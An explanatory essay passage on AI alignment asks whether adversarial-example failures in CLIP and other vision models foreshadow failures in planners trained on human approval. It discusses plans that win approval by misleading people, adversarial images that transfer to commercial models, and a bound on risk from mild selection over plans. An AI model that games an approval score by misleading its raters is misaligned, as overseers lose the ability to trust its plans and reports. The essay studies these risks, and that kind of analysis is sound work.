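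Developers can only train an AI on things they can measure, such as people's ratings. If an AI predicted perfectly which plans people would approve of, it would give high scores to plans that won approval by misleading them. Making the AI more robust would not help, because its predictions would already be correct. CLIPAG made CLIP more robust, for example, but its pictures still contained words from the prompt. Even if Fort's proposal succeeded completely, it would not solve this problem.

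The "forget to spell" projection suggests that such a score might be corrected, but the researchers who built it already knew what to remove. The fault in a misleading plan might be harder to see.

### How far the analogy goes

**CLIP is small and old**, so a more capable model might have better concepts and fewer exploitable errors. Larger vision networks rely more on shape and less on texture to classify objects, which is closer to how people do it. In one test, a network with 22 billion parameters classified by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. But in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI warns against assuming that more capable systems will be robust, since even superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to attack. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang,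 Peetathawatchai and colleagues found that pictures optimized against public CLIP models also reliably misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial models, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to old networks. Their finding concerns how models interpret pictures, though, and a model that misreads a picture may still have a sound idea of what people value.

Matching an image to a caption differs from judging a plan, because a caption usually names what is visible, while a plan's value depends on its consequences and on who bears them. Fort considers vision more constrained than learning values and probably much easier, so continued failure in vision is a bad sign. CLIP's trouble with word order is another, because who does what to whom matters morally. But that weakness may not carry over to a language model that reasons about a plan step by step, since it doesn't have to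 compress the whole plan into one vector, as CLIP does with a caption.

People can tell at once when a picture is bad, so artists who used Big Sleep could discard the many failures and keep the rest. Nobody can inspect the results of a plan this way before choosing it, and the effects of a complicated plan may take years to appear. CLIP's failures are therefore less serious than similar failures in a planner would be.

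Human judgement may not be a perfect check even for pictures. Fort believes that no small change could make a person mistake a cat for a rocket, even if an attacker had full access to the person's brain. A commenter on *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* recalled two almost identical photographs, one clearly of a man and the other of a woman. Someone then linked to a pair of pictures, but that pair doesn't refute Fort, because another reader could see and list differences in the hairline, eyebrows, jaw and shadows in about 45 seconds. The experiments by Gaziv and colleagues challenge his view more strongly. Their changes were larger than those in most adversarial attacks, but still much smaller than the usual difference between two photographs.

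**Sampling may not work as well for plans as it does for pictures.** Diffusion models produce realistic faces because they sample from what they have learned about photographs instead of searching for the most face-like picture. Some participants in alignment discussions argue that a planner could work the same way, by sampling realistic plans and steering them gently towards a goal. Critics reply that people would still want plans better than any they could think of, and that finding such plans takes a stronger search.

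There is a simple limit on what mild selection can do. Suppose a planner draws plans from a prior, keeps the best-scoring fraction $q$ and picks one of those at random. Then

$$P(\text{bad plan after selection})\;\le\;\frac{P(\text{bad plan under the prior})}{q}$$

If one plan in a million is disastrous, choosing from the top 1% raises the risk to at most one in 10,000. Choosing from the top millionth could make disaster certain. This limit on risk also depends on the prior. If the planner learned from human behaviour, plans that people might well try, such as building a powerful AI with a badly chosen goal, would not be rare. If it learned from simulations, it could find plans that no person would think of, but the prior would no longer favour plans that people consider normal.

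Pushing such a planner too hard could produce a workable plan for the wrong thing, much as the BigGAN image that scored well as a cat was a realistic dog. Defenders of these planners also argue that the resulting plans would be unrealistic and would fail harmlessly, like a garbled picture. That may be true of some failures.
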